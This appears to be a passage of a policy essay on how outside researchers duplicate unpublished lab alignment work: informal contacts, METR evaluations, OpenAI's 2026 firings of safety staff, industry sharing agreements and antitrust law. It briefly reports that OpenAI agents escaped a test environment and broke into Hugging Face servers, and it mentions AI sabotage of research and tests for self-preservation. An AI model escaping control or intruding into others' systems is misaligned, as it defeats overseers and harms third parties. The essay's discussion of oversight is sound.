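When an outsider rediscovers a lab's secret result and publishes it, everyone else gains access to it. The outsider may also use a different model or different data, which could show whether the finding holds more widely. The essay on safety hoarding acknowledges this in a footnote, although its main text counts duplicated work as one of the drawbacks of secrecy.

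The value of repeating a lab's unpublished study depends on whether and when the lab publishes. If it never does, nearly all of the outsider's work is valuable to the field, so *r* in the earlier formula is close to 1 and a warning saves nothing. If the lab is only waiting for an embargo to end, the benefit is much smaller. Suppose a lab publishes 26 weeks after finishing its study, and an outside team needs 20 weeks to repeat it. If the team starts on the day the lab finishes, the public gets the result six weeks early. If it starts ten weeks later, its paper comes out four weeks after the lab's and is useful only as an independent check. A temporary embargo can therefore waste more outside work on any one result than permanent secrecy does, though permanent secrecy is worse for the field whenever nobody else finds the result.

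A public paper that repeats a lab's unpublished result is also a less effective check than it seems, because only the lab can compare the two until it discloses its result. If they disagree, the lab's researchers learn that one of them may be wrong, but everyone else sees only the public paper and doesn't know about the disagreement.

One writer on the role of outside groups has suggested, more speculatively, that parallel work elsewhere might expose sabotage of a lab's research by an AI system or a member of staff. This would work only if someone at the lab noticed that the results differed and took the outside result seriously.

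None of this helps with another problem that the essay describes. Outsiders may leave an obvious question alone because they assume a lab is already working on it, and if they are wrong, nobody does the work, whereas rediscovery at least produces a result. The essay also points out that secrecy forces each lab to maintain its own team for each topic, although those teams may understand the methods better because they developed them. An agreement that four companies signed in 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers threats and vulnerabilities but does not appear to include alignment techniques.

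Asking the labs directly can be of limited use, even for an evaluator with their cooperation, as Ajeya Cotra of METR described in 2026. METR spent months preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. Its staff had to show in advance how each piece of information they wanted to share publicly related to that risk. When they asked whether the companies' models reasoned in internal numbers instead of English, all four companies said they did not use such designs. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked interesting. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the answers before METR received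 them.

An outsider who wants to avoid duplication can ask an easier question than METR did, because the outsider already knows what the project is. "Has anyone at your lab tested whether probes still work after this kind of training?" is specific enough to answer, if the recipient knows the answer and is allowed to give it. The outsider faces Cotra's problem again when asking what else the lab has found that might change the plan. The most useful unpublished result may be one that shows the whole approach is mistaken, and someone who has never heard of it won't think to ask about it.

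Cotra would like companies to let outsiders see all of their AI research, but thinks this is a lot to ask because they would have to give up extremely valuable secrets. METR is developing a more modest alternative, in which evaluators work inside the companies for a time. They can come across things they would not have known to ask about, but they can't freely share them. During METR's first exercise of this kind, only one employee had access, and for three weeks that person could not tell their manager how it was going. An evaluator in that position might well discover that an outside team was repeating a lab's finished work and have no way to warn the team.

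## Private contact between labs and outside researchers

Researchers often hear about unpublished work from people they know. A former colleague asks for comments on a draft, or somebody at a workshop mentions that a team has already tried an idea they are considering. Researchers with the right contacts can learn of work this way long before it is posted, but lab employees can share only what their company permits. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom say the company gave their dealings with outside organisations as a reason.

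### What people share before publication

Most of the evidence about comments on drafts comes from acknowledgements. For example, Trenton Bricken commented on Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report, and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic commented on the outside team's 2023 paper. Someone who reads a draft learns enough about the model, method and results to spot an overlap. But a team has usually run its main experiments by the time it asks for comments, so a reader with a similar project can cite the work or change direction, but can't prevent the repetition. Conjecture's draft was unusual because it described unfinished work.

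Researchers can learn of results through conversation before they are published. The former OpenAI technical employee who recalled that the Superalignment team could mostly publish freely also said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The writer who collected this remark thought this might help labs that are close to each other, but doubted that the news would reach labs in China. The remark is one person's recollection and comes without an example. It also concerns breakthroughs, while outsiders are more likely to duplicate small results or failed experiments, which few people would bring up in conversation.

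Published work sometimes discloses part of a private discussion. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses an OpenAI analysis of a training mistake in which the company scored models on their written reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis and said that discussions with many Redwood and OpenAI staff had substantially informed the comments. The review gives the conclusions of those discussions but not the rest of what was said. The reviewer also invited employees of other frontier labs to get in touch about similar documents.

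Researchers who write a paper together know about that project from the start. For example, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to generate more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. They used the scenarios to find gaps in the written rules that labs train models to follow. People at both companies could have warned a colleague who was planning the same study, but they would not necessarily have learned anything about the rest of each other's work.

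A position paper reveals even less, because it mainly records what its authors agree on. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, published one on monitoring models' chains of thought. According to The Next Web (2026), contributors to that paper took opposite sides in a public argument 14 months later. The argument followed unconfirmed reports that OpenAI had deliberately limited visibility into its Astra model to improve the model's capabilities. Writing the paper together had evidently not settled what outsiders could learn about OpenAI's later models.

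Academics who also work at a lab provide another link. Boaz Barak, for instance, has done research at OpenAI while a professor at Harvard. These academics can steer students away from questions the lab has already answered, though they face the same confidentiality problem as lab mentors.

Outside evaluators probably see the most unpublished material. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' chains of thought. It also reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published.

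### Who is left out

The three researchers OpenAI fired had unusually good contacts. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. A student at a university with no alignment group might not know anyone at these organizations.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose *m* people outside a team know about its project, in a community of *N* people. Someone planning similar work asks *q* people chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them knows about the project is roughly

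1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*q*</sup>

Suppose ten people know about a lab's unpublished project, and all ten belong to a group of 50 specialists. An outside researcher who asks five of the specialists at random has about a two-thirds chance of reaching someone who knows. A researcher who can't identify the specialists and asks five people from a wider field of 500 has a chance of under 10%. If confidentiality prevents half of the ten from mentioning the project, the first researcher's chance of hearing about it falls to about 40%. These numbers are invented, and real contacts are not random, but the example suggests why private enquiries might be quite reliable for an insider while a newcomer who makes the same effort learns nothing.

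Asking around also fails when everyone who knows about a project works at the same company. The person moving into AI governance did what most advice would recommend and asked several experts about a planned study, but still duplicated someone's unpublished work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute at OpenAI began after a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July 2026. It let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

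About a month later OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that, according to the company, each had broken the rules more than once and the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Chan reports that OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company has not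 published details of any violation.

The researchers give a different explanation for each dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details of what he had said or when. He responded that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni reports hearing in an exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denies having done so.
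- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni was coordinating work between companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. They say he checked in with his managers, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak, they say, tried to follow existing policies while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. The three also deny leaking information about Astra to a news site, and say the resulting article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

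The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell the evaluator something that company rules forbid. A company can also enforce a rule it had not made clear. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what each person shared and what the written policy said at the time, and neither side has published both. Wang's case has little to do with research contact, since by her own account OpenAI's stated reason concerned an email inbox.

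The material also differed from the alignment results that outsiders might duplicate. Korbak was helping investigate an incident, and Balesni was working on commitments between companies. Neither account mentions an outside team's experiment or a lab's unpublished answer to the same question.

### What is known about the effect on research contact

Korbak and colleagues write that communications about the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Wang has warned that employees who work closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. These people know the staff and report the worry first-hand, but the letter gives no example of an employee who stopped answering outsiders or withdrew from a joint project. METR declined to comment on the firings when NPR asked.

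OpenAI denies that it is pulling back. It says it still intends to bring in outside evaluators, as Sam Altman promised on 12 September. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, one of which is that OpenAI should state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

No published evidence appears to show whether contact between OpenAI's researchers and outsiders has since changed. Joint papers would be a slow way to find out, because one published in December 2026 probably reflects conversations from the spring or summer. Outside researchers could measure any change sooner by recording how many of their questions to OpenAI staff get an answer, if they have comparable records from before October.

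Clear rules would help even if no employee is afraid to answer outsiders. Suppose an outsider asks whether the lab has already tried something. An employee who knows the rules allow it can reply "yes, and I'd choose something else" in a minute, but one who is unsure has to ask a manager, or may find it easier not to reply.

### Two formal channels between labs

Labs also have official ways of telling each other things. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary arrangement that all its members had signed by March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

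- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously.

A lab that discovers a new jailbreak could use the agreement to warn the others. The agreement less clearly covers a new way of training models to be honest, or a failed attempt to find deception with a probe. The Forum describes the agreement as narrowly scoped, and its three categories do not include reports on what members are working on.

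In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols come closest to research methods, but the Forum doesn't explain what they were. It also gives no figures for how often members share information or how many do. The Forum had already helped Anthropic notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing, a small example of labs sharing information through an official channel.

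The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company is a member. Universities and mentorship programmes would apparently have to wait longer.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, they looked for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests, among other things. Anthropic said it wanted to help the field of alignment evaluation mature.

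Outsiders learned more about research from this exercise than they have from the Forum, because a published test shows what a lab considers worth measuring. A group building a test for self-preservation, for example, could compare its approach with two existing ones. But the tests were already in use, the models were already public, and neither lab had to disclose what it planned to study next.

| Channel | Who learns about it | Does it reveal ongoing research? |
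|---|---|---|
| Comments on drafts | Chosen readers | Yes, but usually late in the project |
| Informal conversation | Friends and colleagues | Sometimes, depending on confidentiality |
| Joint papers | Co-authors | Yes, for that project |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator, and the public in part | Some, but the evaluator can't freely pass it on |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Apparently not; it covers risks and weaknesses |
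| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Both labs, then everyone | No, only tests and results for released models |

The Forum could add research to its agreement fairly easily. Each member company might submit a one-line description of its alignment projects, and Forum staff could tell two companies when their entries matched. Companies might accept this more readily than publication, since nothing embarrassing would become public. It would reduce duplication between labs but wouldn't help outside researchers avoid duplicating the labs' work.

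### What antitrust law restricts

Labs compete with each other, so agreements between them can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually apply one of two standards. They condemn some agreements per se, without considering whether the companies had a good reason. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

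Suppose one lab finds that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, and tells a competitor. The competitor can avoid making the same mistake, and both labs remain free to build and sell what they like. If they also promise each other to stop developing such models until an auditor approves, they have agreed to limit output. A court could treat that promise as illegal per se, even if the labs had good safety reasons for it.

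Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, goes through the main possibilities.

| What competing labs might do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or share incident reports | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Exchange alignment methods | Probably lawful, if the exchange leaves out commercial plans |
| Give each other access to unreleased models | Less certain, because access can reveal product plans |
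| Exchange release dates, future prices or customer data | Risky, because it can help competitors collude |
| Agree to pause development | High risk of being illegal per se |
| Agree on prices, or divide up customers | Illegal per se |

Felstead gives the example of two labs agreeing that one will serve only businesses and the other only consumers, partly to avoid duplicating effort. That would be unlawful market allocation. Dividing research questions is different, because both labs can use the answers and sell to everyone. For example, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked openly with other groups on circuit tracing. This distinction would be harder to draw if one lab promised to leave a commercially valuable safety feature to another.

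Antitrust rules matter much less for contact with outside researchers. A student or a nonprofit evaluator does not sell a competing model, so telling them about an experiment is very unlikely to restrain trade. The rules may explain some caution between labs, but they don't explain well why a lab would keep alignment results from everyone else.

Fear of the law can still discourage lawful sharing. Felstead speculates that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, but the companies had other reasons to protect unreleased models, including security and trade secrets.

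### What Felstead proposes

Existing law protects some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, which can include exchanging and analysing research information. A successful antitrust plaintiff can normally recover three times the harm, but only the actual harm if the venture has notified the government. For $10 million of harm, a venture that has given notice would pay $10 million instead of $30 million.

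The protection applies to people who make or carry out a contract, so it might not cover two researchers who swap drafts. It also excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

Felstead prefers a new exemption for sharing information, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange details of cybersecurity threats. A draft from the Law Reform Institute would protect any exchange of information meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". That could include much alignment research, depending on how Congress defined the phrase.

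The government could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wants new ones that explicitly protect joint safety research. The old guidelines had a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. Frontier labs might struggle to meet that condition. But guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, and a later administration could change them.

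A lab with a specific plan can already ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The department can decline to answer, and a favourable answer does not prevent it from suing later. Just Security notes that these reviews often take months. A ten-week project could end before the reply arrived, so a review would suit a standing arrangement much better than a single exchange.

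### Where the question stood in late 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC had started work on new guidance. They opened an inquiry in February 2026 and later extended the deadline for public comment to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

In July, senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill, which Congress had not passed, would let AI companies share information about defined national security risks. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the conduct. The bill would more clearly protect sharing a warning about foreign attempts to copy a model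 than sharing a new method for finding deceptive reasoning.

Most of the public argument was about slowing AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The complaint mainly alleges an agreement to limit development, so even a victory for the plaintiffs might do little to clarify whether labs can legally share research.

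The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse and proposed ways to hold safety talks without an exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

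Most experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers that arguably prevents courts from accepting safety benefits as a justification for reduced competition. The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Telling another lab that an alignment experiment failed, which the Chamber did not ask about, is much easier to defend.
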